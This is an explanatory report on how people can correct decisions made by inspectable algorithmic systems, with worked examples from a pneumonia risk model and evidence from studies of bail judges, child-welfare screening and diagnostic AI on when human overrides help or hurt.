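# Human Correction of AI Decisions When the Decision Process Is Fully Inspectable

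## Inspectable decisions and the ways a person can correct them

Some automated systems make decisions through steps that a person can read in full. Medicine has used such systems for decades. Physicians have written hundreds of point scores that estimate a patient's risk from a few facts, and algorithms now produce equally short scores and rules from data. When one of these systems makes a bad decision, people can read its reasoning, so it seems natural to expect that someone will find and correct the mistake.

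A person needs more than a readable decision process to correct an AI's decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study of the tools that overseers use, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of their own behaviour (not exhausted or drunk, for instance) and want to do the job properly. A readable decision process gives the overseer only part of the knowledge they need. For example, a doctor can follow exactly how a system scored a patient and still not know what is wrong with the patient.

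### What makes a decision process inspectable

A decision process is inspectable when a person can read and reproduce every step from input to decision, and when nothing else affects the result. Being able to reproduce the steps is close to what *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls simulatability, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. The second condition is needed because displayed reasoning can be incomplete, and a legible formula is little use to a reviewer if some other component determines the decision.

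Because "reasonable time" is a loose measure, Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently readable. An unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even in an enormous tree, though, the path for one patient may be short. A reviewer can then check a single decision without understanding the whole tree, which may be enough to correct that decision but is a poor basis for rewriting the tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable methods, caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

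White-box access is permission to see a system's internals, whether or not anyone can understand them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives weights, activations and gradients as examples. Weights are the numbers a neural network stores, activations are the numbers it computes for a given input, and gradients measure how its output would shift if those numbers changed. Auditors with this access can test a system much more rigorously than auditors who can only send queries and look at the answers. But even with all of a large network's weights, they may still be unable to explain its decision in terms a doctor or judge would accept.

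People can inspect a decision process only if they have access to it and can read it. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, does not meet the first condition because its formula is a trade secret. Its documentation suggests that the formula would be readable if the company published it, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018).

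A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after a model has made its decision. Rudin distrusts these explanations because they must differ from the original model somewhere. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race, but both factors correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. Anyone who relied on that explanation to correct the model would look for a race term to delete and find none. Lipton is less critical and grants that post-hoc explanations can inform people without showing how a model works, for example by pointing a doctor to similar past cases. Those cases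 may help the doctor think about a patient, but they do not show which step of the system to change.

### Five kinds of inspectable system

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits decides the case. Rudin gives an example, learned from Florida data, that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. Its three rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the same Florida data, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

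Each node in a decision tree holds one test, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and each answer leads either to another test or to a decision.

In a points score, each fact adds or subtracts a small whole number. Another of Rudin's examples uses five facts to estimate the risk of arrest within three years of release. For instance, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 1 means a risk of 50.0%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

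An additive model is a looser relative of the points score. It sums separate contributions, one for each input, but a contribution may be a curve instead of a fixed number of points. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write the general form as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a starting value, each f is the curve for one input, and g is a fixed conversion such as the one between probabilities and log-odds worked through below. Logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In their model of death from pneumonia, the curve for age runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those of 85 and over. The full model has 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. Few people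 could hold all 56 in mind, but anyone can read them one at a time.

Concept bottleneck models are only partly inspectable. Such a model first predicts named concepts that a person would recognise, then decides from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten predicted clinical features, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist can see the predicted features and change one that is wrong. However, the step from image to features is a neural network that nobody can read, and in the knee model the step from features to grade was a neural network too, though a small one. Their model for identifying bird species used a single linear layer for the second step, which a person could in principle work through by hand.

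### A pneumonia model to work with

A small additive model will serve as the running example. Its numbers are invented. It estimates the risk that a patient with pneumonia will die, from three yes-or-no facts:

log-odds of death = −3.0 + 0.9 (if over 65) + 1.2 (if blood pressure is low) − 0.7 (if the patient has asthma)

The hospital admits patients whose probability of death is 0.25 or more and sends the others home.

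Log-odds are a way of writing a probability so that contributions can simply add up. If p is the probability of death, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. To get back to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

For a patient with all three features, the sum is −3.0 + 0.9 + 1.2 − 0.7 = −1.6. The odds are e^(−1.6), or about 0.202, and the probability is 0.202/1.202 = 0.168. That is below 0.25, so the hospital sends the patient home.

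A reader can see immediately from the formula that asthma lowers the predicted risk. This looks wrong to a doctor, who would expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous. It also changes the decision here, because the same patient without asthma would score −0.9, a probability of 0.289, and be admitted. Three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight kinds of patient, so a doctor can check the model's output for all of them in a few minutes. The hospital admits only patients over 65 with low blood pressure and no asthma.

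The asthma term is based on a real case, but its size is invented. Caruana and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. Several methods learned from the records that asthma lowered the risk of death, a pattern that arose because patients with asthma had received intensive care.

### Four corrections

Suppose a doctor believes that the patient who scored 0.168 should stay in hospital. One option is to fix an input. If the asthma entry came from another patient's file, deleting it raises the score to 0.289, and the same formula now leads to admission.

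If the entries are all accurate, the doctor can override the score and admit the patient. This doesn't change the model, so an identical patient who arrives tomorrow will also score 0.168 and go home unless someone overrides the score again.

An edit changes the decision process itself, for instance by removing the asthma term. It affects every later patient with asthma, including those whose cases no doctor has thought about, so it is both more powerful than an override and easier to get wrong.

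Finally, the hospital can stop using the model, for an afternoon or for good, and doctors go back to deciding unaided. But a self-driving car on a motorway cannot just stop making decisions, so the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, describes a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) divides corrections slightly differently, using "intervention" only for temporary changes, after which the system resumes as before, and "reconfiguration" for lasting ones. This scheme allows for a case between an override and an edit. A plant operator receives an alert that a pump is failing, thinks the alarm is too sensitive, and raises the threshold for tolerable pressure swings on this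 occasion only. Because the old threshold returns for the next case, the change counts as an override in this report, even though the operator changed the rule to make it.

### When there is time for them

A person can correct a system before use, at the moment of decision, or afterwards. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call these the anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous modes. Before use, people set limits and parameters, such as the hospital's value of 0.25. At the moment of decision, they can still change the outcome of the case. Afterwards, they review logs or audit past cases and change how the system will treat future ones. A hospital that discovers a mistake a week later can still call the patient, but the patient will already have spent that week at home.

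Baum and Laux place the boundary between the moment of decision and afterwards at the point where a decision takes effect. If an office holds its decisions for two weeks and releases them only after a reviewer has gone through the batch, that reviewer is still working at the moment of decision, despite the delay. The length of the delay does determine which corrections are practical during it.

| Time before the decision takes effect | Fix an input | Override | Edit | Stop |
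|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks (a batch held for review) | Yes, with time to check the original records | Yes | Yes, with time to test the change | Yes |
| Minutes (a patient waiting in an emergency department) | Yes, if the right value is at hand | Yes | Possible to type in, too quick to test | Yes, if someone can decide instead |
| Seconds (a vehicle in traffic) | Hardly ever | Only by someone already watching, with the controls in reach | No | Yes, if the vehicle can reach a safe state in time |

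With less than about a second to act, a person can't make even the corrections in the bottom row. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct it live, as Baum and Laux point out, although a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance in advance. People have to correct decisions made at that speed before or after use, when a readable rule helps engineers and investigators because they have time to read it.

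### Approving and monitoring

Some reviewers must approve each decision before it takes effect, while others monitor a system that runs without them and step in when they see cause. Baum and Laux compare the approver to a gate and the monitor to a switch. The difference shows in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Suppose the pneumonia patient cannot leave until a doctor signs the discharge. If the doctor is called away, the patient waits. If the discharge instead goes through unless a doctor objects within twenty minutes, the patient goes home. An absent approver therefore delays decisions, while an absent monitor leaves all of the system's errors uncorrected. A required signature counts as approval even if signing has become routine.

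Specialists use "human in the loop", the usual phrase for these arrangements, in conflicting ways, so it is best avoided. Baum and Laux use it to mean that no decision is made without a person's contribution. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applies it to systems in which the AI is in charge and people correct it, and proposes "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person decides and the AI assists. One person can also be both approver and monitor. For example, a driver may have to confirm each lane change, while the car chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver objects.

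Automation bias weakens human approval in practice, although approval is the safer design on paper. The European Commission's text of the AI Act describes this bias as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists, although the evidence against it was visible in the images they were reading. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

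## Deciding whether a person should be able to overrule the system

A hospital or an agency has to decide whether anyone should be able to overrule the system, because a reviewer might always defer to it and change nothing, or might turn a good decision into a bad one. People usually give four reasons for allowing a person to overrule it: the person may know facts the system lacks, a system's faults repeat across cases, someone has to answer for the result, and the people affected need a way to contest it. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and they don't all support the same kind of correction.

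### Four reasons for human correction

The pneumonia model uses three facts about a patient. A doctor at the bedside may notice that the patient is confused, or learn that nobody at home can look after them, and the formula includes neither fact. This extra information justifies overrides only if it makes decisions more accurate. That requires the doctor to tell which details matter, and doctors, like everyone else, also notice irrelevant ones.

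A formula with a mistaken assumption about asthma misjudges patients with asthma in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor who makes the same mistake misjudges only their own patients. This is a good reason to let someone edit the formula or stop using it, but a weaker reason to allow overrides, because an override leaves the fault in place for colleagues who haven't noticed it. The accuracy of edits matters too, since a mistaken edit also repeats across cases.

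Someone needs to answer for the result even when the system is accurate. If the hospital sends a patient home and the patient dies, the family deserves an answer, even if the model is right 99% of the time. But adding a reviewer does not guarantee that anyone is responsible. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they can affect it, know enough about the situation and control their own actions. A doctor with no time to read the file doesn't know enough to be responsible in this sense, even if the hospital can blame the doctor for the death. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks that government oversight rules often create this problem by moving accountability from the agency leaders who choose a system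 to frontline staff who have little power over it.

A recommendation can also weaken a decision-maker's sense of responsibility. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, judges' decisions changed even when the predicted risk did not, so the judges were probably not just learning something new about the defendants. Albright's interpretation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake.

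More public pressure on judges doesn't clearly help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

The last reason concerns the person affected by the decision. A patient whose file contains someone else's record isn't helped by the system being right about almost everyone else, so there is still a case for letting people contest decisions even when the average error rate is very low. Green doubts that a right to human review helps them much, because they have to ask for it after the decision has harmed them, many don't know that they can, and the remedy may come slowly. A readable process removes one obstacle, because the patient can point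 to the asthma entry and explain that it is wrong. But the right still does little for patients if the person who hears complaints can't recognise a good one.

### When review reduces errors

Simple arithmetic can test the argument that review improves accuracy. Let p be the system's error rate, d the detection rate (the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides) and f the false override rate (the share of its right decisions that the reviewer overrides). A reviewer who rejects a wrong decision may replace it with another wrong one, so let r be the share of those overrides that lead to the right decision. With only two options, such as admitting a patient or sending them home, r is 1, because rejecting the wrong option leaves the right one.

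The system's wrong decisions make up a share p of all cases. The reviewer puts right a share d·r of them, which leaves p(1 − d·r). The system's right decisions make up the other 1 − p, and the reviewer spoils a share f of those. In total:

errors after review = p(1 − d·r) + (1 − p)f

Without review the error rate is p, so review reduces errors only if

p·d·r > (1 − p)f

Suppose the pneumonia model makes the wrong decision for 100 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor reviewing its decisions wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 right ones, adding 45 errors. Review then lowers the error rate only if the doctor corrects more than 45 of the model's 100 mistakes. If the doctor corrects 40, 60 remain, and the total is 105, so the error rate rises from 10% to 10.5%. If the doctor corrects 60, 40 remain, and the total is 85, so the error rate falls to 8.5%.

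When there are only two options, the doctor's overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. In the first case 40 out of 85 are right, and in the second 60 out of 105. The doctor in the first case might still look useful, because the 40 patients the doctor helped are easier to see than the 45 for whom the override was wrong.

As the system improves, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. The detection rate must then be a larger multiple of the false override rate for overrides to do more good than harm. The table assumes r = 1.

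| System's error rate (p) | Detection rate must exceed the false override rate by a factor of | False override rate at which a reviewer who catches every mistake only breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 25% |
| 10% | 9 | 11.1% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 2% | 49 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0% |

If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, a doctor who corrects every error but also wrongly overrides 5% of the system's right decisions raises the error rate to 4.9%.

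*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes effectiveness as depending on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. Detectability and the overseer's ability determine d, while r depends more on the interventions. A readable process may raise d by making errors easier to see. It may also raise f if reviewers mistake odd-looking but correct steps for errors.

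### Unequal harms and the cost of review

A plain count treats all errors as equally bad, but sending home a patient who then dies is far worse than giving a bed to someone who didn't need it. Let H be the average harm of an error that the reviewer corrects, h the average harm of an error that the reviewer introduces, and c the cost of reviewing one case, all in the same units. If swapping one wrong answer for another makes no difference, review is worth having when

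p·d·r·H > (1 − p)f·h + c

Suppose the doctor who caught 40 mistakes and introduced 45 only overrides the system to admit patients, and that a wrongful discharge does ten times the harm of an unnecessary admission. The gain per patient is 0.10 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.40, and the loss is 0.90 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.045. Review is worthwhile as long as the burden of reviewing one case is less than 0.355, or about a third of the harm of an unnecessary admission. If the doctor only overrides to send patients home, the gain is 0.04 and the loss is 0.45. Catching 60 mistakes instead of 40 would raise the gain only to 0.06. A hospital could therefore reasonably let doctors override the system to admit patients but not to send them home.

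The term c includes the reviewer's time and any harm from delay, and the hospital bears it for every case reviewed, including those the system got right. When p is small, reviewing every case can therefore be a poor use of doctors' time. Sterz and colleagues suggest selecting which outputs a person sees. In one technique, conformal prediction, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. Sterz and colleagues report that, for certain tasks, people and the system together are more accurate when the person can choose only from that set.

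Selecting which cases to review also lowers the detection rate the formula requires, relative to the false override rate. If a system errs in 20 of 1,000 cases and flags 50 as doubtful, including 15 of the 20 errors, the error rate among the flagged cases is 30%. The reviewer's detection rate then has to be only 2.3 times the false override rate, compared with 49 times across all the cases. However, the other five errors go through without review.

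### Facts that a score leaves out

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what trained staff do with wrong scores. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016 a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, but the fault gave it wrong inputs, such as zeros for facts in a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used records of 11,802 referrals to recalculate the scores and compare them with those the workers had seen.

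Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, hotline workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and 15% of the others. Calls rated highest-risk carried a "mandatory" label, which hotline workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. They chose to investigate 66% of all calls with this label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

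These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure d and f. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and the county didn't expect workers to follow the score every time. The workers were also better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Below the top band, they investigated calls with overestimated scores about as often as calls with correct scores.

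The workers found the errors without reading the model. The tool showed them only a score, without an explanation or its inputs. But they could hear what the caller said and check the county's original records, which had the family's history right, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault. It might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the original records, and then they would have missed more errors.

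A randomised trial in another US child-protection agency gives stronger evidence that such knowledge helps children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose cases went to teams of about five workers. For a random share of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20, calculated by a form of logistic regression on past child-welfare records. The teams were free to ignore the score. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had the score, although teams with and without it investigated the same share of families overall.

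Teams with the score mentioned family structure and recent changes more often in their notes, which suggests that the score summarised a family's history and left them more time to think about the new allegation. They did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Almost all the benefit came in complex cases. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less secure than the finding that the score helped the teams, because legal and practical constraints prevented them from including a group of families for whom the algorithm alone decided.

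### Overrides that make decisions worse

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city could read their risk-scoring system in full, and most of them would have done better to follow it. The system assigned points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions, giving a total from 0 to 30 for the risk of a new arrest. A second score, from 0 to 73, measured the risk of missing a court date. The system converted each total to a scale of 1 to 6 and recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests. All the judges were trained in the scoring and could calculate the detailed points themselves.

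*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 of these cases, which 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants the system would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

Nobody can directly observe whether those overrides helped, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date, so a mistaken detention looks the same as a correct one. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases roughly at random. They compared lenient and strict judges with similar defendants to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge's rate of pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) with the rate the score would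 have achieved while releasing the same share of people. They matched the share released because a strict judge would otherwise look accurate just by releasing fewer defendants.

On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the score and the other 10% did better. Across all judges, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

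The more accurate judges used the facts in the score much as their colleagues did, but they handled other information differently. In a survey, they attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been on release and faced a new charge of serious violence. A judge could see from the score which facts it left out, but not how much weight those facts deserved.

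The law in this city allowed judges to consider only misconduct, so they could not lawfully have overruled the system for other reasons. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent offences or looked at separate groups of defendants. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best 10% reliably, so the court can't reliably limit overrides to those judges.

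Another option is to limit the number of overrides, so that reviewers save them for the cases they feel surest about. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* with 553 workers at a Chinese company whose algorithm decides how to restock more than 59,000 vending machines. Some workers could not override it, some could do so freely, and the rest could lower the planned stock of at most two products per machine. Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without hurting sales, because workers chose better products to override. In the formula's terms, a limit like this helps if it cuts false overrides by more than it cuts good ones. Mistakes in stocking snacks do little harm, but a doctor who had used up the day's overrides might be unable to correct a serious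 error with the next patient.

Showing reviewers the reasons for a recommendation may make them more selective too. In a field experiment on lending, described by one of the researchers in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), some loan evaluators saw the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. They disagreed with it about as often as before, but more of their overrides were good because they could spot when the factors didn't fit together. The bail judges had comparable information and did badly, so readable reasons evidently don't guarantee better overrides.

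### Whether people and AI do better together

The bail study and the child-welfare studies support different conclusions, and a wider set of experiments helps explain why. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It reported each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

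The second result depends heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people did different tasks using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. They identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

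In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings apply closely to overrides. They fit the bail judges well, and they also fit the child-welfare teams if knowing about the current allegation made those teams better than the score at the decision they actually faced. Explanations made no significant difference on average.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. That finding is weak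 evidence about tools like the pneumonia score, because the comparison is exploratory and the analysis left out rule-based aids and simple predictive models. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

An organisation can use a person's judgement without giving that person a veto. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compare the usual arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects the AI's recommendation, with one that combines separate judgements from the person and the AI. They report that combining separate judgements is more accurate. A doctor who decides before seeing the AI's score can't simply copy it. However, the doctor has to do the full work of deciding every time, so this approach saves nothing in c.

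### Oversight as an excuse for a flawed system

Green mainly objects that a rule requiring human oversight can make matters worse even when the reviewers do no harm. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms and argues that they assume an ability to oversee algorithms that most people lack. London police officers, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Because the rule looks like a safeguard, agencies feel safe adopting systems that they would otherwise have to improve or abandon. Green writes that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it often, they should fix it or stop using it.

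Seven of the policies call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines the term, but it generally involves a reviewer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and weighs all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that these requirements help, and cites laboratory research in which transparency made people worse at detecting a model's errors. The example of the bail judges supports Green's argument, since they could read the score and disagree with it.

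Green would require agencies to justify each system in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and then submit the justification to public review. But by "human oversight" Green means a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm makes a particular prediction, so the objection does not weaken the case for having people audit past decisions and edit the rule.

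Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed, but they point to operators who have caught automated errors. They argue that four conditions made this possible: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Later work on overseers' tools adopted the same conditions. Causal power rules out what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that everyone ignores. Epistemic access includes both recognising a risk and knowing which action would reduce it.

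The conditions also help explain how an organisation can undermine its own reviewers. Time pressure limits what a reviewer can find out and may leave no time to act. A hiring manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and guard against unfairness has two jobs that can conflict. According to Sterz and colleagues, accountability may make reviewers more attentive, but a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad decision stand.

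The four conditions give "meaningful" oversight some content, which Green found missing. They don't establish that any particular reviewer meets them, and the definitions deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient". A quick check of the bail court would have found judges with full authority, training and a readable score. Most of them couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong, but it took a study of defendants' later behaviour to reveal that. An organisation that wants to rely on the four conditions therefore needs to measure how its reviewers' overrides affect outcomes, which is close to the evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

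### When the system outperforms the reviewer

In medical diagnosis, the gap between system and reviewer can now be large. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026), which Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes as a simulated panel of clinical experts. The system works through a case in stages, choosing tests and debating possible diagnoses before settling on one. It is not inspectable in the way a points score is, but it shows how hard it can be for a person to correct a system's decisions.

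Park (2026), in the South Korean outlet iNews24, reports that the MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Diagnosis has many possible answers, so r matters. Suppose a physician reviews the system's diagnoses on the hard cases and, after rejecting one, is right 36% of the time. The system's error rate is 0.17, so review reduces errors only if

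0.17 × d × 0.36 > 0.83 × f

which means that d must be more than 13.6 times f. A physician who catches half of the system's mistakes can afford to reject fewer than 4% of its right answers. If r is 0.22, the figure for physicians without references, d must be more than 22 times f. Even a physician who caught every mistake and never rejected a right answer would only bring the error rate down from 17% to about 11%.

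This calculation takes r from physicians who worked alone, and the study did not test them as reviewers. The cases the system gets wrong may be harder than average for people too, or they may be easy for people. The physicians were also generalists, and Park reports a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would handle such cases in a real hospital. A specialist might have a much higher r. A physician who doubts a diagnosis can also order another test or call a colleague without having to supply a better diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish outcomes for patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

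If the gap holds up there, the case for letting a generalist routinely replace the system's diagnosis becomes very weak, but the case for letting the same doctor fix an input doesn't. Simulated cases come with correct files, while real files can contain errors that staff can spot without any skill in diagnosis. A nurse may know, for example, that a blood sample belongs to the patient in the next bed. An accuracy of 83% is also an average, so the errors could fall mostly on one group of patients or one disease. A person who audits past cases may find that pattern even if they can't diagnose any single case better than the system.

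The reasons for human override that don't rest on accuracy also still hold, but they are no longer reasons to let the doctor at the bedside overrule the system. The hospital's leadership can answer for the decision to use the system, and a specialist with time to reopen the case can hear a patient's complaint.

A hospital that still keeps a doctor as a general safeguard has to consider whether the doctor will keep paying attention. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as an AI improves, so a better AI can produce a worse combined result. The doctor's detection rate would then fall when, under the formula, it needs to rise. A doctor with a narrower job, such as confirming that the tests belong to the right patient, at least has a specific kind of error to find.

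## Checking that the process on display is the one that decides

A hospital that buys an inspectable system usually receives a display, such as a formula, a list of rules or a chart of reasons. Doctors can use the display to correct the system only if it matches what the system does. Someone who hears that a system is fully inspectable should therefore ask whether a person can reproduce the output from the display, whether anything outside the display changes the output, and whether the named inputs mean what their labels say. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about how a model works must be falsifiable, and each of these questions leads to a test that could in principle prove such a claim wrong.

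### How to run the checks

An auditor can test whether a display is complete by recomputing a sample of decisions by hand. For the pneumonia model, the auditor picks past patients at random and works out each score from the formula and the recorded inputs before looking at the system's output. A patient over 65 with low blood pressure and no asthma should score 0.289. If the log shows 0.310, the hospital may be running an older version of the formula, or the system may use a term that the display omits. Apart from rounding, the two scores should match exactly, so even small differences matter.

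A small sample can catch a common fault. If a hidden component changes 5% of decisions, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one changed decision, since 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95. If the component changes 1% of decisions, the auditor needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

Recomputing can miss a hidden factor that stayed the same throughout the sample. To look for one, the auditor submits the same patient's record several times, changing only details that the formula doesn't use, such as the postcode, the insurer or the time of day. If the output changes, the display is incomplete. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the display is complete, because the auditor may not have thought to vary the factor that matters. White-box access helps because the code shows every input the system receives.

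Both of these tests take the recorded inputs as given, so the auditor also has to trace a sample of them back to their source, such as the patient's chart, the laboratory report or the patient. Some entries will be wrong. COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, has more than 130 inputs, and Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain at least one error. If the errors are independent, the share is 73% for 130 inputs, compared with 3% for three. A label can also be misleading for every patient, for instance if the "asthma" field records that someone once prescribed an inhaler. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable additive rules, warns that its rules may reflect measurement artifacts and that users shouldn't treat them as diagnostic thresholds without expert validation.

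Four kinds of system fare very differently on these checks:

| System | Can a person recompute the output? | Does anything undisplayed change it? | Do the inputs mean what their labels say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | Yes | No, if the formula is the whole system | Only the source records can tell |
| Post-hoc explanation of an opaque model | Not reliably | Yes, the opaque model decides | Perhaps, but the model may not use them |
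| Concept bottleneck model with leakage | Not from yes-or-no concepts | Yes, if the display leaves out the exact scores | No, the scores carry extra information |
| Readable planner with opaque perception | Yes, once the perceived objects are known | The camera image, by way of those objects | Only a comparison with the scene can tell |

### An additive model and a post-hoc explanation

An additive model easily passes the recomputation test, but its curves may still not make sense. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that common methods learn curves and surfaces so irregular that practitioners can't meaningfully interpret them or check them against what they know. A doctor could look up the contributions for ages 67 and 68, add each one correctly, and still not know why the second is much higher. Koike's alternative restricts the surface for each pair of inputs to a simple hill shape. On six datasets,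 it was about as accurate as standard additive models that don't include pairs.

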